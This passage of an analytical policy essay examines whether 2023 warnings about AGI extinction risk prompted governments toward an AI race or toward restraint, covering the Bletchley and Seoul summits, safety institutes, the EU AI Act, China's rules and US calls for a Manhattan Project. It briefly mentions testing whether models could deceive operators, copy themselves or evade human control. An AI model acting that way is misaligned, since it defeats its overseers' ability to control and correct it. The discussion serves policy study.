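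This plan gave some reason to fear that governments would race to build AGI, since it was urgent, state-funded and aimed at national advantage. But its whole budget was less than half a day's worth of the private investment that Russell later described to the Senate.

The taskforce then turned toward safety. In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and on 18 June he made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, the taskforce's chair. In April Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a main task before the summit, and AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models. Ministers told UK Parliament that they had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce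 on 7 September.

### Sunak and the extinction statement

On 26 October, six days before the summit, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and said leaders had a responsibility to take such warnings seriously. He said humanity might lose control of a superintelligence in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", but told people not to lose sleep over it and pointed out that some experts thought it would never happen.

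Sunak thought that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly judge risks to national security. Both points could have supported licenses or compulsory tests, but he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He wanted to encourage innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would first learn to evaluate the models itself, through what he called the world's first AI safety institute.

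Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), called Sunak's view of the science "overly bleak" and said it ignored years of research into how AI works and how to reduce its risks. The Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, contrasted Sunak's energetic diplomacy on future risks with his light touch at home, which it attributed to enthusiasm for AI's economic benefits.

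Sunak showed that enthusiasm in the speech. He promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer that businesses, researchers and the government would share, and another £100 million to speed up the use of AI against incurable diseases. He repeated the warning in public and responded with a testing body, a conference and help for British industry.

### How China came to sign

Britain announced on 19 September that it had invited China to its global AI summit. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said Britain could not protect its public while excluding "one of the leading nations in AI tech" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, 2023). Ministers gave Parliament the same reason and mentioned AI's possible use in biological and cyberattacks.

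Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him to reconsider inviting China and to work with allies instead, but he refused. Two weeks before the summit, Washington tightened its chip controls. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), China had accepted the invitation but still seemed to be keeping open the option of withdrawing at the last minute.

China attended the summit, and its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared the stage on the first day with Raimondo, whose department ran the chip controls. Wu said Beijing was ready to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reported that he also defended the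 open release of AI models and said every nation had the right to develop AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, took this last remark as an allusion to the chip controls.

China signed the summit's declaration that day. Wu also joined the government leaders' closed meetings on the second day, which the organizers did not publicly acknowledge at the time, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

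### What the countries promised at Bletchley

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They endorsed a mild form of the extinction warning, agreeing that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The causes they listed included "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not want.

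The signatories made non-binding promises to identify shared risks, develop policies suited to their own circumstances, support an international network of safety research and meet again in 2024. They also encouraged companies to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous abilities.

The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration set no limit on the power of a model, no test that a model had to pass and no penalty for a country that did nothing. The declaration did not mention extinction, AGI, chip controls or military uses of AI. The signatories agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, so Britain could sign without changing its white paper.

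Some participants wanted much more. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records proposals that governments could turn voluntary commitments into law, test models during training, and in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise. These proposals resembled what Bengio and Russell had asked of the Senate. Participants left them all for later summits.

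On the second day a smaller group agreed on a plan for testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) listed the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. China was not among them. The governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own testing teams and to share results with countries where companies would offer the models. The companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models. The plan was more practical than the declaration, but it was also voluntary.

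### A testing institute without powers

Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November. In a foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States responded with an enormous state space program. She used the comparison to justify a body that would "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

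The institute would test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, and whether the models' safeguards worked. It would also test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt when people tried to intervene, since these abilities might lead to loss of control. Ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute still needed it. The government also gave it priority use of Britain's new AI supercomputers.

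It had no power over companies. Officials wrote that it was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. It also depended on developers to give it access to their systems. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading company that had allowed anything close to pre-release testing.

Access improved later that year. In November the British and American institutes published joint results from their pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Britain's new Labour government had promised in July to set legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it introduced no bill by the end of the year.

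### Was the summit only talk?

Critics could point out that several governments at Bletchley were competing hard with each other. Drexel told Time that people who thought the United States and China were coming together missed "the forest for the trees". He said Washington had used its chip controls to declare "something close to economic war" on China over AI. He added that American diplomats often complained that China put its wider rivalry with America ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris.

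Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, replied that rivals could cooperate on a narrow danger without becoming friends. The United States and the Soviet Union had done so in 1968, when they agreed on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty is a useful precedent, but it bound its members, whereas the Bletchley signatories had promised only to keep talking.

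Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the summit more modestly in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He conceded that both the declaration and the testing agreement were "relatively thin on detail". He thought the event was really a conference, and that calling it a "summit" misled Europeans into expecting a binding text. But he thought the realistic alternative was no meeting at all, and that excluding China would not have slowed its development of AI. He also suggested that the summit had pushed Washington to publish its own policy, Biden's executive order, just before the meeting began.

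Martin found that people at Bletchley disagreed about what the problem was. Some feared extinction, some thought the risks were mild, and others, including Martin, wanted to deal with several separate and manageable dangers. He worried that those who feared extinction would draw attention away from present harms. He wrote that governments had made that mistake with the internet, when they prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and neglected the ordinary software flaws that criminals and spies were exploiting every day.

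The testing bodies are the best evidence against the charge that the summit produced only talk. Sunak said in October 2023 that only the developers were testing their models for safety. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the British taskforce as the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and by the end of 2024 the British and American governments both had such teams at work. They do not refute Drexel's argument, however, because governments can test their companies' models while competing with each other.

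### The Seoul summit and the safety report

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies made new commitments there. They included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government, each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in early 2025, explaining how it would measure risks and at what thresholds it would consider them intolerable. Each company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds.

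The White House had obtained no such promise in July 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Bengio welcomed the new commitments. But each company would choose its own thresholds, governments would advise only "as appropriate", and no government could punish a company that broke its commitments.

In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities, such as helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, would pose a severe risk. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not join this agreement.

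The ten countries and the EU that had backed the Bletchley testing plan also signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They wanted a network of safety institutes to align their research, standards and testing, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree first international network of AI safety institutes*. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counted new institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore since Bletchley, and a safety unit in the EU's new AI Office. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members included Kenya but not China.

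The summits also produced a scientific report. Sunak wanted something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that summarizes climate research for governments. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the writers and invited countries at Bletchley to appoint representatives to an advisory panel. The British institute provided the staff, and the writers would summarize existing research without making policy recommendations.

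Bengio's team published an interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* just before the Seoul summit and the first full version in January 2025. The contributors disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI, and said so. The report gave governments a common account of the evidence, including evidence for the danger the signers of the extinction statement had in mind, but it did not require governments to do anything.

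### Europe's binding rules

The EU went further in regulating AI than any other Western government. The European Commission, its executive arm, had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers later added duties for developers of general-purpose models. They agreed on the main terms in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. The Act took effect on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later.

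Every developer of such a model must document it, give businesses the information they need to build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open models have some exemptions. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Outside researchers have estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, which would put it above the European threshold and below the American one.

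A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. It can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models to the group. Developers of models in the group must evaluate them, including by red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, although lawmakers delayed this power until August 2026. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Biden's order, American officials could only demand information.

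European lawmakers repeated the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control" in the Act's preamble. So at least part of the summit's language entered a binding law within a year, even if much of the law came from earlier work.

Competition nearly weakened these rules. In November 2023, less than three weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany did not want to burden their promising young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Most other negotiators insisted on legal duties and got them. But the Act does not cover AI that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would do little to stop a European state from building AI for its armed forces.

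### The G7's voluntary code

The G7 leaders began talks on AI at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, they published guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. They asked companies to test models before and after release, report what the models could and could not do, share information about incidents and guard against theft. They also listed risks to look for, including models that could help with weapons or copy themselves.

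Companies could ignore the code without penalty. Participants at Bletchley expected it to become a baseline for frontier developers, and leaders at Seoul promised to help put it into practice, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The G7 also excluded China. Trager thought Washington preferred to keep advanced AI among its allies, using the G7 to coordinate with them and chip controls against rivals. He said there were "real reasons to question" whether the controls would be enough. Drexel thought they might help, because if China's leaders decided they could not keep up, they might push for strict international safety rules that would slow America too, though Campos had predicted nearly the opposite.

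### China's rules and its proposal to the world

China made binding rules before the EU did. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued interim measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August. Companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public had to use training data from lawful sources and prevent illegal content. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider also had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government.

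These rules count as restraint because they put conditions on AI in response to its dangers, but officials were mainly concerned about political speech. Services had to uphold "core socialist values" and could not generate calls to overthrow the state. A company could train a model of any size for research or internal use without following the rules. The regulators also encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips and software, and dropped some of the strictest demands from their April draft.

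President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. He announced it at a forum on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program. The Chinese government called for AI to remain under human control and for countries to cooperate on governing it. It also opposed barriers and unilateral coercive measures, which Chatham House interpreted as a reference to the American controls. The initiative created no legal duties. It suited China's interests as well as its stated concern for safety, because a rule against restricting technology would benefit a country facing chip controls.

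Some Chinese scientists had concerns beyond censorship and trade. On 26 October Andrew Yao, one of the country's most famous computer scientists, joined other academics in calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel found this surprising because Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions. He thought officials might have approved it in advance, either because they shared the concern or because taking part in safety talks would give Chinese companies time to catch up.

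### The United Nations

Cleverly chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Secretary-General António Guterres told members that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. He supported a new UN body for AI, perhaps modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Altman had suggested to the Senate in May. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also spoke.

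China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted regulation to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". Russia's representative doubted that the council was the right place to discuss AI and preferred a longer debate among specialists. The council can impose legal obligations on every UN member, but it adopted no resolution on AI that day.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, more than 120 countries sponsored it, including China, and it passed without a vote. The assembly encouraged members to develop safeguards and to close the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI. It also called on governments and others not to use AI systems that could not operate in line with human rights law. The resolution excluded military uses and did not bind states. Few governments had much to lose by supporting it, which helps explain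 the consensus.

In July the assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, with the United States among its sponsors.

### The talks in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI directly. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the White House and the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese delegation. The two sides exchanged views on AI's risks and how each country managed them, but issued no joint statement.

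The Americans also raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. On the same day, Biden announced that he would double tariffs on Chinese semiconductors to 50%.

The two governments reached one specific understanding six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not put it in a treaty or arrange any way to check compliance, and it did not affect how either country developed AI. But it was the first time the two leaders had jointly ruled out a particular use of the technology.

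## Did the warnings cause the response?

Governments' actions in 2023 can show whether warning them about AGI starts a race only if the warnings influenced those actions. The evidence of influence is good for Britain, fair for parts of Biden's executive order, and poor for the European and Chinese rules, which officials were already working on before 2023.

### What officials said at first

The White House changed its tone during the spring. On 30 March, eight days after the pause letter, a Fox News reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about a prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die". She laughed (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*) and would not say whether the administration wanted Congress to regulate AI (Fox News, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*). Five days later, Biden said it remained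 to be seen whether AI was dangerous (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’*).

On 30 May the same reporter asked Jean-Pierre whether Biden agreed with the extinction statement. She took the question seriously but did not answer it. According to Rev's (2023) transcript, she said that the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities, and that companies had to ensure their products were safe. She also attributed the statement to Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, so she had probably not studied it.

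The next day, John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, went further, saying that officials were taking the matter "extremely seriously" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). But he said their concern went back to the start of Biden's term, and he cited a White House meeting with technology executives that Harris had hosted on 4 May.

On 1 June, in his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy*, Biden (2023) said he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". Eight weeks earlier he had doubted that AI was dangerous. He attributed the warning to the meeting rather than the statement. He had just told the new officers that AI might change the character of war, so he presented AI's danger and its military power together,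 as Campos had feared, but he proposed no action.

All this shows that the warnings reached the top of the American government. It is weak evidence that they changed policy, because a spokesman asked about human extinction is unlikely to say the government is ignoring it. The same is true in Canada, where a senator read the statement to the public safety minister on 31 May, according to the Senate of Canada's *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Blumenthal's shift from unemployment to extinction between May and July is stronger evidence, because he raised extinction without being asked.

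### Britain's change of course

Rishi Sunak shared the extinction statement on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." On its own, this reply was as weak as the American ones, but little more than a week later, on a trip to Washington, he announced the summit on AI safety. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers at the time as panicked, and linked the panic to both the statement and ChatGPT.

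But Sunak's interest began before the statement. He had met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before it appeared, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), and had also raised AI at the G7 summit in Japan. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported that he already planned to raise it with Biden the following week. The White House announced Sunak's visit on the morning of 30 May, so the two governments must have arranged it before the statement came out.

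The meeting with the chief executives was a chance to warn Sunak, since all three soon signed the statement. One of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, briefed him during 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Many of the same people gave both the public and the private warnings in the same few weeks, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the response.

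The timing of the policy change is better evidence of the warnings' effect than anything Sunak said. GPT-4 was already out when ministers published their light-touch white paper in March and founded a taskforce in April to build British capabilities, so the arrival of chatbots cannot by itself explain why they turned that taskforce toward safety in June. Between April and June, Hinton left Google to speak more openly, Sunak met the chief executives, and hundreds of experts signed the statement. Public alarm about chatbots was also growing, so the warnings were not the only thing that had changed.

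Sunak quoted the statement again in October, when he announced the AI Safety Institute. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), he said he wanted to be "honest" with the public about the risks, and he listed weapons, terrorism and crime before extinction. He had already drawn attention to the statement in May, before he had a summit or an institute to defend, which makes it less likely that he found it afterwards to justify those decisions.

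On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the whole statement on AI extinction risk to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). She then asked lawmakers to adopt the AI Act quickly and reminded them of her 2019 promise to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. The statement therefore gave her an argument for finishing a law she already wanted. It may have had more influence on her call for a global scientific panel on AI, like the one on climate change. In the same speech, she announced that European start-ups could train models on the EU's supercomputers.

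### The advisers

Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) described a less visible route by which safety advocates reached officials. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had long worried that AI might threaten human survival. It had paid for more than a dozen fellows, through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

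Four of the senators most active on AI employed one of these fellows. Those of Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who ran the Senate's AI forums with Schumer, worked on AI or biosecurity, and Blumenthal's had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, and more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 to RAND, a large think tank that advises the government. So the public warnings and much of the private advice had a common funder.

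Private advice sometimes came before public proposals. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several policy groups and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff members of both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Altman proposed licenses to the Senate four weeks later. In September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks, and the Republican Mitt Romney said afterwards that such testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

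Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk, or direct them to particular offices. Blumenthal's spokesman said the senator made his own decisions. Bordelon's critical sources assumed the influence existed and thought it harmful. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, expected the influence to distract Congress from the errors and biases of existing systems and to produce licensing rules that protected the biggest companies.

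Whatever influence these fellows had in Congress produced little law. Blumenthal and Hawley put licensing into a legislative framework that Congress never adopted. Heinrich, Rounds and Young later helped write the 2024 roadmap, which stopped well short of licensing.

The link to the executive order is clearer. In late October 2023 RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had earlier worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, told staff at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Politico reported in December that RAND had helped draft the order, including its reporting requirements, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s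 Executive Order* (2023). A hostile letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), alleged that RAND had an "outsized role" in the order's section on safety, but noted that a RAND spokesman had described only initial recommendations for some provisions.

Matheny had reason to praise his staff's work, the spokesman had reason to play it down, and the Republicans who wrote the letter had reason to exaggerate it. In all three accounts, RAND supplied ideas for the order, but none establishes that donors chose those ideas. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, though critical of such ties, cautioned that officials' links to a think tank did not mean that the think tank or its donors were dictating their opinions.

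If Matheny's remark about export controls was right, an institution that received money to study catastrophic AI risk also helped tighten the controls on China. This gives Campos some support, although Washington had started the chip controls a year earlier for its own reasons.

### Other explanations

ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the most obvious rival cause. ABC7 News' *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* tied the growing calls for regulation to breakthroughs like ChatGPT. On 4 May 2023, before the extinction statement, a senior official attributed the administration's new AI measures to the accelerating pace of innovation and the new tools reaching the market (White House, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements*, 2023). The trade publication MeriTalk reported that in April Jen Easterly, head of the federal cybersecurity agency, had called AI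 "the biggest issue that we're going to deal with this century". She compared it with nuclear weapons, so at least one senior official thought of AI as a weapon before the extinction statement.

The chatbots also helped to cause the warnings. The pause letter defined its request by reference to GPT-4, and many people spoke up in 2023 because progress had surprised them. Similar warnings had circulated for years before ChatGPT and led almost no government to act. The warnings probably needed the chatbots to be believable. Without the warnings, the chatbots could have led officials to think about cheating in schools, disinformation and jobs instead, as several senators did in May.

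Companies had their own reasons to encourage a government response and to keep it mild. Altman asked the Senate for licensing rules, but he also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's draft rules before partly retracting the threat, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) argued that the statement's lack of detail suited the chief executives because it left their options open. Company influence is a plausible explanation for the voluntary promises and testing agreements of 2023 and 2024, but a weaker one for the executive order's compulsory reports, though these were only a small burden on the companies.

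The companies did not all want the same policies. Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Hassabis had briefed Sunak on the existential threat, but in November 2024 he addressed the cabinet of the next prime minister, Keir Starmer, and presented AI as an answer to the government's problems, according to the New Statesman article. The ministers agreed at that meeting to commit themselves to AI.

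Britain was also looking for a role. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023), published the day after the statement, explained that Britain had failed to persuade Washington to set up something like the US-EU trade and technology council, and risked being squeezed between the United States and the EU. Sunak said that week that Britain could take a "leadership role" in regulating AI, and he returned to the theme at London Tech Week in June, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. His spokesman later said it was logical for Britain and America to be at the forefront because they had the leading companies (LBC, *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*). This ambition explains why Britain wanted to host a meeting on AI, but not why the meeting was about catastrophic risk, since a prime minister looking only for prestige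 could have held one about growth.

Finally, several governments were already regulating AI before the 2023 warnings. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what people see online, took effect in March 2022. Its regulators published draft rules on deepfakes in January 2022 and finalized them later that year. Chinese officials had also considered some of the dangers that worried the signers. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards called for regulating systems that might threaten humans, and a 2019 white paper raised the possibility that algorithms might improve themselves.

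### Would governments have acted anyway?

In November 2023, days after Biden's order and the Bletchley summit, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who wrote about AI forecasts, argued that governments would have responded even without the warnings. People worried about extinction had long assumed that governments would ignore the danger, and Barnett thought events had refuted them. Governments had responded while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. The timing suggested to him that impressive language models had prompted them, rather than any special push by safety advocates.

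Barnett gave three reasons to expect this to continue: people think ahead and often listen to experts; AI would improve gradually and visibly, giving society time to study its failures; and people naturally don't want AI to kill everyone, with or without a movement. He expected rules to become stricter as models improved, and gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models before 2035. He concluded that advocates should worry less about whether regulation came and more about its quality. He also distrusted broad public campaigns.

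One reader replied that these policies did not "just happen", that safety advocates had put a huge amount of work into them, and that the world would be in a very different position without that work. The reader drew nearly the opposite lesson, that organized effort had succeeded and advocates should do more of it. Others agreed and added that the work would matter more as companies lobbied against regulation.

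Barnett listed the pause letter and the extinction statement among the signs that society was responding by default. But advocates had written both as part of the push whose importance he doubted, which weakens his evidence. His opponents' case has a weakness too, since advocates have reason to credit their own efforts, and the EU and China had been regulating without much help from them.

Another reader suggested comparing countries. Concern about extinction was less popular and less influential in China, yet China had passed rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and European officials had written their AI Act before the concern was widespread. By contrast, the reader thought people worried about extinction had strongly influenced key provisions of Biden's order, and that without them it would have looked more like the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House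 document about harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The reader concluded that governments wanted to regulate AI anyway, and that the important thing was to make the rules effective. Barnett replied that he had drawn the same lesson.

The comparison fits the measures of 2023 and 2024 fairly well. Britain and the United States, where the warners were most active, produced testing institutes, voluntary promises and reporting duties concerned with extreme dangers. The EU and China produced the binding law. If warnings mainly increased the amount of regulation, Britain and the United States should have regulated more than the EU and China. The warnings seem instead to have affected which dangers officials looked for. But the four governments differ in many other ways. Britain and America had the leading companies to protect, Congress rarely passes technology laws, and the Chinese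 government censors the internet regardless of warnings about AGI.

The warnings also reached other countries, which makes the comparison less clear. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and European lawmakers put the declaration's phrase about control into the EU's AI Act. The Act would almost certainly have passed without the warnings. The extra duties for models with "systemic risk" are harder to judge, because negotiators settled the main terms in December 2023, after the warnings, the American executive order and the Bletchley summit. China's rules on generative AI would have come anyway, since they continued its earlier rules and mostly dealt with speech.

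The American chip controls would also have continued, because officials had designed them in 2022 and needed to close a loophole. Biden would probably have obtained some promises from companies and signed some order on AI, given how much his officials were already doing in early May. The compute threshold, the tests for self-copying and the clause about models that evade human control are much less likely to have appeared without people inside and outside the government who feared losing control of AI.

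Britain's safety measures are the least likely to have happened without the warnings. Sunak might still have hosted a summit, but he would have had less reason to devote it to the dangers of frontier AI or to invite a rival government to discuss them. The taskforce already had its £100 million and would probably have kept spending it on what ministers had created it for, British AI capabilities and public services.

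## Did any government start a crash program, then or later?

No government started a crash program to build AGI in 2023 or 2024, and none had openly done so by March 2026. But American policy turned sharply toward competition after November 2024, and officials began to compare their AI plans to the Manhattan Project.

### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo had in common

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the two best-known American crash programs with ordinary federal energy research. In 2008 dollars, the atomic bomb cost about $22 billion over five years and the Moon landings about $98 billion over fourteen. Each took 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product (GDP) in its most expensive year. Federal energy research after the 1973 oil shock cost $118 billion over 35 years and never passed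 0.1% of GDP.

The government also ran both programs and was the customer for what they produced. Each had a single goal, and anyone could tell when it had been reached, whereas energy officials wanted cheap, clean and secure energy all at once. Both programs also had a rival to beat. American scientists feared a German bomb, and Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space.

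Secrecy mattered only for the bomb, since Apollo was public from the start. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the bomb project, and in February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave it a blank check while knowing almost nothing about it. A crash program for AGI would therefore have public money approaching 0.4% of GDP, central direction, a rival who set the pace and AGI as its stated goal. It would probably also be secret if officials thought of AGI as a weapon.

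The history of the atomic bomb is also a reason to look beyond 2023. Scientists began warning in 1939 that Germany might be building an atomic weapon, but President Franklin Roosevelt did not give tentative approval for an American one until January 1942. A government that took the AI warnings as a reason to build might have taken just as long to start. But the scientists of 1939 asked Washington to speed up atomic research, while the signers of the 2023 pause letter asked for the opposite.

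### Public and private money in 2023 and 2024

American GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024, so a program on the Manhattan Project's scale would have cost nearly $120 billion that year. The Pentagon's budget request for AI was $1.8 billion, up from roughly $800 million in 2021, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Senate roadmap's $32 billion a year, had Congress approved it, would have been about 0.1% of GDP, the same share as energy research at its peak.

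The new safety bodies were far smaller. If Britain's taskforce had spent its whole £100 million in one year, that would have been about 0.004% of British GDP, roughly a hundredth of the share of GDP that the bomb project took at its peak. Neither the British nor the American institute built its own models.

Private investors spent on a different scale, putting $109 billion into American AI and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI in 2024, as the law professor Gilad Abiri noted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The American figure is a little under 0.4% of GDP, about the same share as the Manhattan Project received in its peak year, but the money went to competing companies, many of which were not trying to build AGI.

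### The call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report, according to MeriTalk. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI and data center companies, and a "DX" rating from the Pentagon, which gives a project priority access to scarce materials.

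The proposal identified a rival, gave the state a role and made AGI the goal. But the commissioners named no sum and gave no specific investment strategy, Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Their definition of AGI was also muddled. It would be "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive field and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so nobody could have said when the program had succeeded.

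Two of the commissioners explained their thinking to Axios (2025) the following February. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, wanted the government to sign contracts with AI companies, as it had with industry for the bomb and the Moon landings. When the reporter asked whether he had considered that humans might lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He accepted that there were risks "along the way" that the country would have to confront. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about complacency while China surged ahead.

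Kuiken's answer is close to the reaction Campos feared in 2022. Kuiken had heard about the danger and still wanted his own government to get there first. He described the danger as a problem to deal with during the race rather than a reason to stay out of it. It is unclear from the interview where he learned of the danger.

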